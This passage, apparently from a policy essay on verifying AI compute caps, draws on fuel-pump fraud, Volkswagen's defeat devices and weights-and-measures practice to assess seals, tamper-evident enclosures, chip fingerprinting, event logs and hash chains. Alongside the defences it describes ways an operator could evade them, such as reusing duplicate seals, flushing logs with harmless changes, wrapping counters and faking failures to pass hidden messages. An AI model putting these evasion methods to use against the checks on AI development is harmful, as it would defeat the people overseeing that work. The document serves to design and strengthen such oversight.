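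Volkswagen's customers were unlikely to complain, because a driver can't see or smell how far a car exceeds its limit for nitrogen oxides and pays nothing extra at the pump as a result. People who breathe the exhaust can't trace it to a particular make. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the cheating when they measured emissions on the road and found that they did not match the test results. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the study. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. When regulators confronted the company, it first denied using a defeat device, then admitted it in September 2015 (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

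The cars had been on sale for about five years when the researchers' results reached Volkswagen, and the company took another 18 months to admit the cheating. It eventually pleaded guilty to three felonies. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion.

The researchers had two advantages that outsiders would often lack with compute. They could obtain the cars, and any car of an affected model could provide the evidence because the software was in all of them. A university could similarly buy or rent a few accelerators, run calculations of known size in many different forms, and compare the counts. That would be a good way to find a flaw or a deliberate trick that the manufacturer had built into the design. It would not find an operator who had altered the chips in its own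 data centre, since no outsider can buy or rent those.

### What routine tests missed

| Case | Who gained | What the cheat altered | Result of official tests | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles pumps | Fuel seller, from a high reading | Chips that controlled the pumps | Passed at the usual test amounts | Drivers' complaints, then undercover purchases of unusual amounts |
| SunMart pumps, Texas | Fuel seller, from a high reading | Calibration of the pumps | Failed repeatedly | The pattern of failures across one company's pumps |
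| Volkswagen diesels | Carmaker, from a low reading | Engine software | Passed | Independent measurements on the road |
| Shrimp in Los Angeles | Shop, from a high reading | Nothing; the clerk weighed the bag too | None that would have helped | An undercover purchase |

The Texas case is the exception. It shows that routine inspection can expose crude cheating if someone looks at a company's results as a whole, because each failed pump on its own could pass for poor maintenance. A compute regulator should therefore compare an operator's test results across all its sites and over several years.

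In Los Angeles and in the Volkswagen case, official tests failed because the cheats knew what the tests would be. Better design can make tests harder to predict, but in both cases officials looked again because people outside the testing program found a discrepancy. Drivers compared the pump's reading with the capacity of their tanks, and the West Virginia researchers compared emissions on the road with emissions in the laboratory. Neither comparison needed much precision, because the fraud was many times larger than the permissible error.

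Mismatched totals could also have exposed the cheating at the fuel stations. If every pump at a station delivered 7% less fuel than it displayed, the station would record sales of 100,000 gallons for every 93,000 it took from its tanks. An inspector could have found the gap by comparing sales records with delivery invoices, without testing a pump.

For compute, the gaps would be harder to interpret. Suppose the operator in the earlier example runs its accelerators at 40% utilisation, but its meters read 15% low. Anyone who calculated utilisation from the reported FLOP, the number of chips and the hours would get 34%. That would look unremarkable, since Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 25% on a commercial cluster. A meter that hid five-sixths of the work would imply a utilisation below 7%, and an inspector would have good reason to ask why the operator had bought so many chips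 and left them nearly idle. These cross-checks can catch large frauds, but under-reporting of 15% could pass for legitimate variation in utilisation.

Slow discovery is another difficulty. Prosecutors took about three years from the first complaints about Mepco to charge anyone, and Volkswagen's scheme lasted longer. The training run in the example takes 90 days. If discovery took three years, the operator could finish a dozen such runs and release the models first. Late discovery still allows fines, which may deter a company that expects to be around to pay them, but it can't undo the training.

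### Who would report a compute meter that reads low

Drivers found the Los Angeles fraud because they were the victims and handled the product themselves. No one is in that position under a compute cap, so the suspicion that starts an investigation would have to come from somewhere else.

Employees are the most promising source of information. The Los Angeles fraud needed very few people. The prosecutor Thomas Papageorge told The Christian Science Monitor that it did not require the help of station managers, and that possibly nobody at the stations knew about it. A few technicians might be enough to falsify a compute meter too, but many of the engineers on a large training run would have a good idea of how many accelerators it used and for how long, whereas a station cashier could not know the true volume of fuel.

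Those engineers would not normally know the figure that their employer gave the regulator. A simple remedy would be to require operators to show staff the reported total for each run they worked on and give them a confidential way to dispute it. Anyone who had watched 20,000 chips run for three months could then see that a report of half that was false. Small understatements would still be hard to spot from memory, and staff on other projects might not know about a secret run at all.

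Volkswagen is a discouraging precedent for relying on employees to report cheating. The company accepted responsibility for what its employees had done, and the scheme covered two generations of engines, yet a university's measurements led regulators to confront the company. Legal protection and rewards might persuade more employees to come forward, but a regulator would be unwise to count on that, and employees in a state-run programme would face much greater risks than those in a private firm.

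Rival firms have a clearer motive, because a competitor that exceeds the cap gains an advantage over firms that obey it. Fuel sellers oppose pump fraud for the same reason. The president of the Michigan Petroleum Association was delighted with the sentence in the Michigan pump-fraud case, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that most businesses strongly support measurement regulation because it keeps competition fair.

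A fuel seller who suspects a nearby station of cheating can buy fuel there and measure it, preferably in an amount inspectors don't usually test, such as nine and a half gallons. An AI developer can't check a rival's compute use as directly. It can study the rival's finished model and judge from experience how much compute the training should have needed. If the rival has published the number of parameters and training tokens, the standard formula gives an estimate. Otherwise, the rival can reply that it has found a more efficient method, which is often true in this industry. Rivals also have reason to make unfounded accusations, since an inspection would burden a competitor. Their complaints, like those from drivers about fuel pumps, could justify a closer look but would rarely be proof.

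Chip makers know how many accelerators they have shipped to a customer, and power companies know how much electricity a site has drawn. A false compute reading doesn't harm these suppliers, so they have no reason to complain about it, but a law could require them to report their figures for comparison with the operator's.

Outside auditors could do part of the customer's job if they don't depend on the company they audit. Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Justice Department required the company to retain an independent monitor for three years. Volkswagen could propose three candidates, but prosecutors chose among them and could reject all three. The company also had to promise not to employ the monitor, or the monitor's firm, for at least two years after the monitoring ended.

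## What a seal shows and what it does not

An inspector sees a meter only occasionally and relies partly on its seal to judge what happened between visits. An intact seal suggests that nobody has interfered with the meter, but that conclusion is sound only if interference would probably have broken the seal, the seal is the original one, and someone competent has looked at it.

### When an intact seal is evidence

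According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), tampering should leave a trace that is easy for an inspector to notice and hard for the attacker to hide. A seal therefore has to cover every practical route to the protected part. Some researchers propose filling a computer's case with radio waves, so that a probe pushed inside would disturb the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) explains that the signal must reach the whole interior, and warns that a determined attacker might try to predict the sensor's response.

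A seal cannot reveal a cheat that was already in place when the inspector attached the seal. Volkswagen's cars left the factory with software that recognised emissions tests, so a seal on the engine computer would have stayed intact throughout the fraud. A fuel pump inspector at least partly avoids this problem by testing the pump before sealing it.

An operator who can obtain a duplicate seal can open the meter and reseal it with the duplicate. The usual defence is a serial number, which the inspector records where the operator can't alter it. High-security seals for shipping containers carry the number on both halves, so that nobody can replace just one half.

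Finally, a seal reveals tampering only if someone inspects it. Entrust's *Physical Security*, from the documentation for a line of devices that store cryptographic keys, describes a device whose inner module is covered in hard epoxy to resist tampering. Damage to the epoxy would also be evidence of an attack, but the module sits inside a sealed case where nobody can inspect it, so Entrust counts the epoxy only as tamper-resistant.

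Outside inspectors rarely visit data centres, but this may be changing. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia will send inspectors to overseas cloud providers to check that nobody has illegally diverted its chips. These inspectors could examine seals on the same visit.

### How much an inspector may conclude

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the quality of a seal affects the conclusion. For an intact seal it is

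P(tampering | intact) = P(intact | tampering) × P(tampering) ÷ P(intact).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator has tampered with 2% of its enclosures. The inspector misses 20% of the tampering because the seal looks intact. Accidents, wear and repairs also make the seals on 5% of the untouched enclosures look broken. An enclosure whose seal looks intact then has a

(0.20 × 0.02) ÷ (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.4%

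chance of being one that the operator tampered with. For a seal that looks broken, the same calculation gives (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or about 25%. Three out of four broken seals are innocent, even though the seal works fairly well.

| Situation | Tampering missed | False alarms | Chance of tampering if the seal looks intact | Chance of tampering if it looks broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
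| Starting case | 20% | 5% | 0.4% | 25% |
| Attacker who can usually defeat the seal | 80% | 5% | 1.7% | 8% |
| Fewer accidental breaks | 20% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 77% |

If an attacker can usually defeat the seal, finding it intact provides almost no reassurance. It lowers the probability of tampering only from 2%, the figure without an inspection, to 1.7%. Reducing accidental breaks hardly changes what can be inferred from an intact seal, but it makes a broken seal fairly strong evidence of tampering rather than just a reason to ask questions.

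These figures are for one enclosure, and an operator would have to tamper with many to hide much of a large training run. If the operator opened 500 enclosures and had an independent 1% chance of leaving a trace on each, the chance of leaving no trace on any of them would be less than 1%. Petrie and Aarne accept that some older seals are breakable but similarly think that an operator could hardly tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

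This argument has two weaknesses. First, the chances may not be independent, because a technique that defeats one seal will probably defeat others of the same type. Layering different kinds of protection, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would help with that. Second, false alarms could hide real tampering. At a site with 20,000 enclosures and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the inspector would have to pick out about five genuine traces from nearly a thousand innocent breaks.

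### What American inspectors seal

NIST's *Audit Trail Criteria* (2003), a slide presentation on scales, summarises the history of the American rules. Before 1979, they permitted only lead-and-wire seals, and required them only on adjustments that affected a device's performance. Adhesive seals became legal in 1979. In 1985, the rules extended the sealing requirement to all adjustable electronic components. Since 1989, they have also accepted electronic records of changes, such as event counters, in place of a physical seal.

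As devices gained more settings, regulators had to decide which ones mattered. NIST lists five principles:

1. The need for a seal depends on how easily a setting could help someone commit fraud and how likely the fraud is to go undetected.
2. Functions in routine use, such as entering the price per pound, do not need a seal.
3. A setting does not need a seal if choosing it wrongly would cause an obvious error.
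4. If the device has a menu of options for a setting, the seal must cover access to the menu.
5. A setting does not need a seal if changing it requires a physical act, such as cutting a wire.

A scale's seal, for example, must protect the number of readings that the scale averages to get a weight, but need not protect product codes or the display's refresh rate. A hidden switch between units of measurement needs a seal only if the display does not show the unit.

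Most of this carries over to an accelerator with a built-in compute meter:

| Part or setting | Seal or log it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware that counts operations | Yes | A small change could lower every reading and still look plausible |
| Setting that decides whether padding counts | Yes | It usually changes the total by a few percent, which nobody would notice |
| Setting that identifies the number format | Yes | Recording 8-bit work as 16-bit would halve the count |
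| Debugging menu that gives access to the counters | Yes, at the point of access | Sealing each option separately would be impractical |
| Choice of model, data and job schedule | No | The operator changes these every day |
| Unit in which the meter reports | No, if the report states it | A thousandfold error would be obvious |
| The chip's circuits and wiring | Yes | A skilled operator could alter them |

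The last row departs from NIST's fifth principle. The exemption presumably works for scales because few shopkeepers would rewire a scale to gain a few cents per sale, and an inspector might see the damage. A company or state that runs a large data centre has engineers, money and privacy, so physical alteration is one of the main dangers.

The principle about obvious errors is also less reliable for compute. A shopper would notice a scale that weighed an apple at ten pounds, but nobody watches an accelerator's count that way. An error would be obvious only if the regulator's software checked for it, for example by rejecting any count higher than the chip could reach at its peak rate.

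NIST also distinguishes adjustment parameters, which technicians expect to change when they correct a device's accuracy, from configuration parameters, which they normally set once, at installation. Mechanical meters need adjusting as they wear, but digital counters don't drift, so nearly all of a compute meter's settings would be configuration parameters, except perhaps the calibration of a power sensor. Any change to a configuration parameter after installation would need an explanation.

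### The secure enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose protecting the hardware with a secure enclosure around the accelerator and its guarantee processor, the small processor that monitors the chip's work. The enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. They favour more than one layer. Tampering with a chip-sized enclosure would probably take advanced laboratory equipment, and a larger enclosure around it would make that equipment harder to get into place.

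The enclosure's wall could contain a mesh of fine conductors. Breaking through the mesh would change its electrical properties, which a sensor could detect. Other sensors could detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading sensors around the enclosure and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one sensor. A battery would keep them running if someone cut the power.

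The mesh can also serve as a physical fingerprint, because manufacturing leaves each one slightly different. The device measures its own mesh and calculates a secret key from the result. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can't reproduce the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that such an enclosure protects the device even while it is switched off, without a battery. But generating the key may take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would combine the fingerprint with active sensors that respond in milliseconds.

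When the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign reports. The accelerator may still work, but it can no longer produce a signed record that an inspector would accept. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send a signed "all OK" signal, and that inspectors investigate any that stop. That would be much better than a lead seal, because an inspector could learn of a break-in during a 90-day training run instead of on the next visit.

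*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that the detection system should be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise a hacker might be able to erase the keys of an entire data centre.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough to verify compliance but not to enforce it. Verification concerns past use. An operator who wants to appear compliant has a reason to leave the enclosures alone, because breaking them would destroy the proof and attract attention. Tamper evidence does not stop an operator who is willing to break the rules openly, such as a state that has decided to leave a treaty. That operator could open the enclosures, remove the controls and continue training.

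For enforcement, the enclosure would therefore have to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker could get past the controls. One option is to build thousands or millions of tiny one-way electrical links into the chip, which a break-in would switch so that the chip can't work. Another, which would be easier to add to existing designs, is to charge capacitors during normal operation and discharge them into critical circuits during a break-in.

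If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a site with 20,000 accelerators would have 20 false alarms a year. With tamper evidence alone, each would require a visit, a test and a new key, whereas permanent disablement would destroy an expensive chip each time.

### Heat, repairs and the evidence so far

Accelerators are hard to enclose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points to their cooling and their fast connections to other chips, both of which have to pass through the enclosure's wall. One Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. For air-cooled chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any direct view inside, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. Liquid coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and release its heat at the wall.

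Larger enclosures need less redesign for each type of chip, but someone has to open them more often. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) derives a failure rate from the training of Meta's Llama 3 model, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 interruptions in 54 days. That is about one failure per 50,000 hours of a chip's running time. At this rate, an enclosure around one chip would have a failure about every six years, and an enclosure around a rack of 72 chips about once a month. Not every failure would require a repair inside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, so that a rack could keep working after several failures without anyone opening it.

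It is unclear how well such an enclosure would withstand a serious attack. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), an earlier statement of the proposal, aimed for protection even against states. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still thought a state could probably compromise the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters because an attack may be affordable on one chip but not on 5,000.

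They estimated that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators would take two to ten person-years, and recommended attack tests by outsiders before deployment. TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures with layers of sensors for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement posted by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. A project in the PL Network directory reports demonstrating prototypes of tamper-proof compute hardware. Published attack tests on a complete enclosure around a working AI accelerator are harder to find.

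In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a method for a related problem, confirming that the chip in front of the inspector is the one on record. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends partly on small manufacturing differences, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The inspector sends a random number that changes the details of the race, so the operator cannot replay an old answer.

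Tee and Happel ran the program on 24 Nvidia H200s, ten times for each of two random numbers. They used eight runs as the reference and tried to match each of the other two to its chip. A single run, which takes about three seconds, identified the chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs, they identified it every time.

This is promising for a small test, but the program only had to find the closest match among 24 known chips. To detect a substitute that is not on the list, it would need a limit on how much two fingerprints from the same chip can differ, and Tee and Happel found that runs on one chip occasionally differed a lot. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable through transport, restarts and temperature changes. A matching fingerprint would also confirm only the chip's identity, so the meter could still have been altered.

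### Procedures for using seals

Expert testers have defeated many of the seals in common use, including sophisticated electronic ones. One team of testers, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, concluded that the type of seal matters less than how people use it, and that simple changes could often make a seal much more effective (DC Velocity, *It's in the way that you use it*).

For a data centre, good procedure would begin with the regulator locking up and counting unused seals, since a stolen genuine seal is more useful to a cheat than any forgery. The inspector who attaches a seal would record its number, position and appearance, and keep the record away from the operator. Inspectors would train on seals that testers had opened and closed again, because someone who has seen only intact seals may not know what to look for. At the end of a seal's life, an inspector would remove it, examine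 it closely, ideally in a laboratory, and then destroy it to prevent reuse.

The choice of seal also depends on where it will be used. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which developed software for choosing seals for nuclear material, notes that some seals must last for years in harsh conditions, while others are in mild conditions or need to be replaced often. A seal inside a server would have to survive years of heat and moving air.

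Regulators can also find weaknesses earlier by involving testers in the design. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL 2010) describes how this led to an improved adhesive seal for nuclear inspectors. The approach takes more time and money at the start but reduces the risk that a seal will fail in use.

Procedure helps only if people keep following it, and the Los Alamos team complained that users almost never made the simple changes that would have helped. If a proper examination took five minutes, one inspector would need about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to examine a seal on each of 20,000 accelerators. An inspector with that many seals would probably start glancing at them, and a glance may miss the kind of careful tampering that matters. With one seal on each rack of 72 chips, the job would take about 23 hours.

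### What a broken seal should trigger

According to NIST's slides, a broken seal indicates that someone had access to the protected settings. It does not show that anyone changed them. At the failure rate above, the site with 20,000 accelerators would have about ten failures a day, or roughly 860 during a 90-day training run. If one in five failures required opening an enclosure, repairs alone would break more than 170 seals.

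If a regulator treated each of these as a violation, it would mostly punish honest operators and give their technicians a reason to hide accidents. If it always accepted repairs as an explanation, an operator could tamper with an accelerator whenever it broke down. Petrie and Aarne recommend rules for maintenance access, so that nobody can use a repair as cover for tampering. An operator could, for example, give notice before opening an enclosure, film the work, and keep the old seal and any replaced parts for the inspector.

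Whatever the explanation, the meter should pass a new test and receive a new seal before anyone relies on it again. California has a similar rule for repaired fuel pumps. An enclosure that has erased its key would need a new key.

When a seal is found broken, a regulator has to decide how to treat the count since an inspector or an "all OK" signal last confirmed that the seal was intact. The regulator could assume that the accelerator ran at its peak rate for that whole period. In the example of 20,000 accelerators with a cap of 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the operator's true total was about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, at 40% utilisation. If 200 of the accelerators had broken seals for the full 90 days, this rule would raise the total by only 1.5%. About 1,670 accelerators, or 8% of the site, could have broken seals before the assumed total exceeded the cap. If the chips could run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic,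 a cautious regulator would use that rate, and the limit would fall to about 3% of the site.

Under this rule, an accidental break does little harm to an honest operator, and an operator who breaks a seal to lower the count gains nothing if the inspector notices. The operator also has a reason to report a break quickly, because the assumed total keeps growing until an inspector tests and reseals the meter.

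The regulator should also look at the pattern of breaks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests screening a data centre's network traffic for suspicious failure rates, since an operator could fake failures to send hidden messages. A similar check would work for seals. If one site opened three times as many enclosures as others with the same hardware, or if its breaks clustered on the accelerators used for one training run, the regulator would have grounds for a full inspection even if each repair had a plausible record. After an unexplained break, the regulator should examine that accelerator and its neighbours more closely, but it could reserve penalties for concealed breaks, false repair records and evidence that someone altered the meter.

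## Audit trails that record every change to a meter

Unlike a broken seal, an audit trail can show what someone did to a meter's settings. The simplest kind is an event counter, which goes up each time someone changes a protected setting. An event logger also records which setting changed, when, and to what value.

### Why regulators accepted electronic records

Physical seals do not suit every device, which helps explain why the American rules accepted audit trails in 1989. A lead-and-wire seal works well on a screw under a cover, but a technician may be able to change a setting stored in software from a keypad or another computer, with no cover to open. According to Measurement Canada's *Field Inspection Manual*, some types of device can't take a physical seal, so they have event counters or audit trails instead.

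Even where a seal would fit, it may also lock functions that don't affect measurement. Measurement Canada's *Principles for Event Loggers* (1999) explains that a logger leaves the owner free to change those functions while protecting the settings that affect measurement.

An audit trail also provides more information than a seal. According to NIST's training slides, it shows how many times someone has changed the settings, and whether the changes were to calibration or configuration. Owners can use it to catch employees who tamper with a device. A seal would look the same after an honest repair and after a fraud. An event logger might show a single calibration on the date of a mechanic's invoice if the repair was honest, whereas a fraud might appear as a change soon after each inspection that is reversed just before the next.

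### The three categories for scales

How detailed the record must be depends on how someone could reach the settings. In the 2026 edition of Handbook 44, Baucom and colleagues list three categories for scales:

| Category | Who can change the settings | Required protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only someone at the scale | A physical seal, or two event counters, one for calibration and one for configuration |
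| 2 | Someone using a remote device, once hardware at the scale (such as a switch) allows access | A physical seal on that hardware, or the same two counters; the scale must also show clearly that it is in remote configuration mode |
| 3 | Someone using a remote device, with no restriction or only a software one, such as a password | An event logger |

NIST defines a remote device as one that can change the scale's settings but is neither a permanent part of the scale nor necessary for weighing. A laptop on the same shop counter as the scale would qualify, because the definition doesn't depend on distance.

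The stricter rule for open remote access makes sense because a cheat could alter the scale and restore it from a distance. Making each change in person takes more time and carries more risk, so a simple count of changes may be enough to prompt questions.

Each record in the event logger must contain the counter's value, the setting that was changed, its new value, and the date and time. The record doesn't have to include the old value, which an inspector can find in the previous record for that setting if the logger still has it.

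The logger must have room for ten records per sealable parameter, but never has to hold more than 1,000. The limit applies to the log as a whole, so one setting that changes often could use up most of the space. When the log is full, each new record replaces the oldest. According to NIST's slides, the data must also survive at least 30 days without power.

The current edition requires a scale with open remote access to make a printed copy of the log available, through the scale or another device on site. NCWM's *S&T 2026 Annual Meeting Agenda Addendum Sheet* (2026) contains a proposal to require scales and 14 other kinds of device to make the log available at the time of inspection, on paper or electronically. NIST's *Inside the 2026 NCWM Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that the 2027 edition will include this requirement in multiple sections.

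The existing rule for electric vehicle chargers is looser: the owner "may" provide the information electronically instead of on paper. In NIST's *Review of Block 3 Items Category 3 Method of Sealing Paragraphs* (2026), officials worried that owners could take this to mean that showing the log at all is optional, and asked how an inspector could then check the device.

### How an inspector reads the record

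*Inspecting Equipment with Audit Trails* (Williams, 2003) describes how to inspect an audit trail. The inspector looks up in the type approval certificate how to open the trail, because the method usually differs between manufacturers. The inspector then records or prints the contents, leaves the viewing mode, and compares the values with those from the previous visit.

Suppose a scale's calibration counter read 014 last year and reads 017 now, while its configuration counter still reads 003. Someone has calibrated the scale in three sessions and has not changed its configuration. The owner should be able to produce service records for all three sessions. It would be more worrying if the configuration counter had risen to 004, since technicians normally set those parameters only once.

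According to NIST, a counter rises by one for each session in which someone makes changes, whether they alter one setting or forty, so it does not show how much changed.

A change is not necessarily a violation. Williams advises inspectors to consider the audit trail together with the test results, complaints and the history of the business when deciding what to do. Canada is stricter. If a logged event calls for a new meter verification, Measurement Canada gives it the same legal consequences as a broken seal.

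### How large the log must be

A scale with 40 sealable parameters needs room for 400 records. If its settings change once an hour, the log fills up in 400 hours, or about 17 days. An inspector who came once a year would find records covering less than 5% of the time since the last visit.

The counter would not make up for this. It has three digits, so it returns to its starting value after 1,000 changes, or about 42 days of hourly changes. In a year it would wrap around eight times and finish 760 higher, and an inspector who trusted it would conclude that there had been 760 changes instead of 8,760.

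| One change every | 400-record log is full after | Three-digit counter repeats after |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 7.7 years | 19 years |
| Day | 13 months | 2.7 years |
| Hour | 17 days | 42 days |
| Minute | 6.7 hours | 17 hours |
| Second | 6.7 minutes | 17 minutes |

These figures hold if each session produces one record. Few shops would change a scale's settings even once a week, so the American minimum is ample for honest use.

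A cheat can make changes much faster. Someone with remote access could make a fraudulent change, reverse it later, and then run a program that makes 400 harmless changes to push the evidence out of the log. An attentive inspector would notice 400 changes within a few minutes, but could no longer tell what had happened before them. If the program brought the total to exactly 1,000 sessions, the counter would also return to the value in the inspector's notes.

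A longer counter solves part of the problem cheaply. A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values, so at one change a second it would take 136 years to repeat. To preserve the records themselves, a regulator has to set the log's capacity and the inspection interval together:

capacity ≥ highest possible rate of new records × longest time between readings.

If the regulator reads the log once a year, 400 records would be enough for one change every 22 hours. The regulator could require a larger log, read it more often, or have the meter block further changes once the log is full of unread records. Blocking changes protects the evidence best, but it could prevent an honest operator from installing an urgent repair.

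### What a compute log should contain

Operators update the firmware of data-centre accelerators over a network, and software controls who has access. A compute meter built into such a chip would therefore belong in the strictest category and need an event logger. NIST's *General Code* (2026) also requires the seal or audit trail to reveal any update to metrologically significant software, meaning software that can affect the measurement.

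A regulator could move the meter into the middle category by requiring a physical switch that enables firmware updates. With one switch for each rack, updating the whole site of 20,000 accelerators would take a technician about 23 hours, as long as examining one seal on each rack. That may be worthwhile, since metering firmware should rarely change and, without the switches, one remote command could alter every meter on the site. However, the switches would also delay updates that fix security flaws.

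Many events besides firmware updates could affect the count or help an inspector interpret it:

| Event | Details to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Update to metering firmware | Old and new versions; who approved it | It could alter every later reading |
| Change to a metering setting | Old and new values | A wrong number format could halve the count |
| Restart or power loss | Running total before and after | A lower total afterwards would mean that part of the count had disappeared |
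| Clock adjustment | Old and new times | A wrong clock would misdate other records |
| Use of the debugging menu | Who opened it and what they used | It may give access to the counters |
| Tamper alarm or opened enclosure | Which sensor or seal; the repair record | The inspector can match it to the physical seals |
| Chip replaced or moved | Identities of both chips; new location | Every accelerator needs a continuous history |
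| Lost contact with the outside copy of the log | Start and end of the gap | Records from this period deserve a closer look |
| Official test or new seal | Result; seal number | It gives the next inspector a starting point |

Every record should also include the time, the chip's identity and the running total of operations. The total would let an inspector correct a false count. Suppose someone makes the meters at the site in the earlier example count only half the operations between day 30 and day 40 of the 90-day training run. The site performs about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP in those ten days, but the meters add only about 3.45 × 10^24 to the total. An inspector who had the totals from day 30 and day 40, and a record of the setting that changed, could double the difference between the totals to recover the true figure.

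The American minimum would be too small for such a log. If each accelerator generated five records a day, mostly from restarts and routine maintenance, a 400-record log would fill up in 80 days, and by the end of a 90-day run it would have lost the records from the first ten days. Keeping every record would take little storage. The whole site would generate nine million records in 90 days, and at 200 bytes each they would take up 1.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Printed at 50 records a page, they would fill 180,000 pages.

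The records could go to a central logger, which NIST's slides allow for networks of scales. Under the same slides, a scale that can also work alone must keep its own counters. Keeping a counter on each accelerator would help too, because an inspector could compare it with the number of that chip's records in the central log.

Measurement Canada also requires the device and its logger to be interlocked, so that nobody can change a protected setting without creating a record, or create a record without making a change. If the logger is remote and the connection fails, the device must block the change. An accelerator could likewise block new metering firmware until the logger confirmed that it had stored a record of the update.

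### How hash chains expose deleted records

Measurement Canada's principles also call for numbered records, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a missing record. Numbering would not expose a cheat who replaced record 120 with a harmless record of the same number, but a hash chain can expose both missing and replaced records.

A hash function converts data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes, that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can find other data that gives the same one. In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on the previous hash as well as on the record:

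hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where H is the hash function, rₙ is record number n, and hₙ is the resulting hash. If someone alters or removes record 120, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

An operator who controls the whole log could alter record 120, recalculate every hash from there onwards, and produce a valid chain. An inspector can detect this by keeping a copy of a later hash where the operator can't change it. The rewritten chain won't match a saved hash of record 130, but the change will go unnoticed if the inspector's latest copy is from record 100. Cutting off the end of the log also leaves a valid chain, so the inspector can detect it only with a saved hash from the missing part.

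The time between copies therefore determines how much an operator can rewrite. If every accelerator's latest hash left the site once an hour, an operator could falsify at most the last hour without contradicting an earlier copy. The site could combine its 20,000 latest hashes into one and send only the combined hash. Over 90 days, these hourly combined hashes would total about 69 kilobytes. To check one accelerator, the inspector would ask for all 20,000 individual hashes from a given hour and confirm that they produce the combined one.

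The copies could go to a regulator or to several treaty parties. Petrie and Aarne mention a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to rewrite, as a way to prove that a piece of data existed by a certain date. A hash doesn't reveal the record behind it if the record includes a random number that keeps outsiders from guessing its contents. The chip would also have to sign its hashes with a key that the operator can't use, or the operator could invent an entire log.

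A hash can prove that a record is missing but can't restore it. An operator might destroy an incriminating part of the log and blame a failed disk. The regulator should therefore receive the full change records as well, which is easy at 1.8 gigabytes per run. For any remaining gap, it could apply the rule suggested for broken seals and assume that the accelerator ran at its peak rate throughout.

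### Logs of the computation itself

A change log records changes to the meter but not the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne propose logging that work too. At random moments, the system would take a snapshot of an accelerator's memory and store the snapshot's hash in secure hardware. During an audit, the developer would hand over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed from one snapshot to the next. A developer who had secretly trained another model would have to invent a computation that led to exactly the recorded contents to hide it.

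The log could also include each kernel, a small program that the accelerator runs. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator may run ten kernels a second and that each would take a kilobyte to describe. For 20,000 accelerators over 90 days, that comes to about 1.6 million gigabytes.

The main objection to these audits is that they could expose a developer's secrets. They might also occupy skilled engineers for a long time, particularly if developers use very different model designs. To protect secrets, Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the log on site and opening it only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or giving regulators access after a delay. But if the delay were longer than the training run, a regulator enforcing a cap would learn of a violation only after the run had finished.

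Firmware versions and meter settings reveal little about a model, so an operator could send the change log to the regulator continuously and keep the more sensitive records on site.

### False readings without a logged change

A meter can give a false reading without any change that its logger would record. The firmware may have contained a cheat from the start. Someone may feed false signals to a power sensor. An attacker may exploit a software flaw to alter the count in memory, bypassing the update process. An operator of current GPUs would hardly need such a flaw, because they can already reset or forge the counters.

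The logger is especially vulnerable if it is part of the software it monitors. The Los Angeles defendants allegedly reprogrammed pump chips. If those chips had also kept an audit trail, the new program could have left its own installation out of the record. A compute logger would be safer on a separate processor with its own protected memory.

Measurement Canada says that an event logger supplements a physical seal but doesn't necessarily replace it. Many devices with loggers still need seals on their hardware, connections and firmware. A log also can't replace a test of the meter's accuracy, because a meter that has always undercounted may have a log that shows no improper changes.

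### Making sure that someone reads the log

An audit trail does little to deter tampering if operators know that nobody reads it. Nine million records are too many for a person to read, and Measurement Canada warns that too much additional information makes it harder to extract what matters. It requires that inspectors be able to tell easily, for instance from a simple indicator, whether anyone has reprogrammed a device since its last meter verification.

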